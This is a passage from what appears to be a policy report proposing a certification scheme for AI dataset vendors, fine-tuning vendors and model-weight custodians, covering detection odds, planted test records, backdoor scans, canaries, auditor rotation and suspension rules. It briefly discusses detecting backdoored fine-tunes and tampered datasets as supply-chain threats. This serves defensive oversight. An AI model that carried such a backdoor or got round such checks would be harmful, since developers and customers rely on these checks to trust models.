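Automatic tests change these figures a lot. A test with a 1 percent chance of detecting the cheating each time it runs has a 97 percent chance of detecting it at least once if it runs daily for a year. That would make even the 90-day suspension a sufficient deterrent in this example. However, the calculation assumes that each run has an independent chance of detection, and repeating the test won't help if it can't recognise this kind of cheating at all.

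Penalties such as losing a certificate can deter a supplier from knowingly cheating. They do little about a supplier that has been careless without realising it, or about an intelligence service that bribes a supplier's employee and doesn't care whether the supplier keeps its certificate. Against these threats, the certifier has to find the problem before it does harm, so the chance of detection matters more than the penalty.

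Penalties can also discourage honest reporting. If a supplier thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone else will discover a theft, reporting it makes financial sense only if the penalty for a reported theft is less than a tenth of the penalty for being caught hiding it.

### A scheme for the three kinds of supplier

The table combines these checks into a scheme. The frequencies are starting points that the certifier should adjust as it learns how much each test catches.

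| | Dataset vendor | Fine-tuning vendor | Weight custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Signed list of sources, changes and any models that wrote records | Signed record of the original model, data, program and random numbers | Daily fingerprints of every model file; attestation from the hardware where available |
| Tests of the product | Random records and automatic scans for every batch | Comparison with the original model and a backdoor scan for every job | A fingerprint check whenever a model is returned; no test for theft |
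| Unannounced tests | 60 planted records every quarter | Repeat runs of one job in ten, chosen after delivery | Canaries and exposed-key searches daily; two break-in tests a year |
| Site review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly at every site that holds weights |

Checking one fine-tuning job in ten, with a 90 percent chance of detecting cheating in each job checked, would deter a vendor if the penalty exceeded about 11 times its gain from cheating on one job. For dataset vendors, the four planted tests would cost about $40,000 a year, roughly ten times what CTPAT spends on a member. Small vendors would need help paying for the tests.

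The supplier should not choose its auditor. The certifier would charge fixed fees, assign auditors at random, and send a second team to repeat a tenth of the work, as in the Gujarat trial. No auditor would examine the same supplier two years running. For custodians, the certifier would choose auditors from a small group of vetted specialists. Their detailed notes would stay at the custodian's site because they would be very useful to a thief.

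Suppliers would have to warn affected customers within 24 hours, and the certifier within 72 hours, of suspecting that somebody had accessed or altered the customers' material. This duty would cover weights and datasets as well as personal information. Each notice would list the systems that the supplier had not yet ruled out. Such a list would have helped Fireworks' customers in the month after its first bulletin. The certifier would pass on warnings about shared software, so that a firm like Mercor could learn of a compromise at LiteLLM even if LiteLLM was slow to contact Mercor.

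The certifier would write its suspension rules in advance, which CBP failed to do. It would suspend a supplier immediately for refusing a test, hiding an incident, or leaving a key in use for more than a day after learning it was public. It would expel a supplier for three years for giving false evidence. A supplier that reported an incident promptly would keep its certificate while it fixed the cause, unless customers were still in danger.

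Certifiers need to tolerate some test failures, because even a good vendor will occasionally miss a record. A dataset vendor that missed more than three of the 60 planted records might get a second test and be suspended if it failed again. A vendor that usually misses 2 percent of records would fail both tests about one time in 1,000, while one that misses 20 percent would almost always fail both.

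Suspensions could cover a single activity or site, much as OpenRouter withdrew the status of particular endpoints. To get the certificate back, the supplier would have to pass the test it had failed, under a different auditor. A public register would list every suspension with its date and reason.

Developers would also test the same fixed share of deliveries, chosen at random, from certified and uncertified vendors, and send the results to the certifier. Testing certified vendors less could make them look better than they are.
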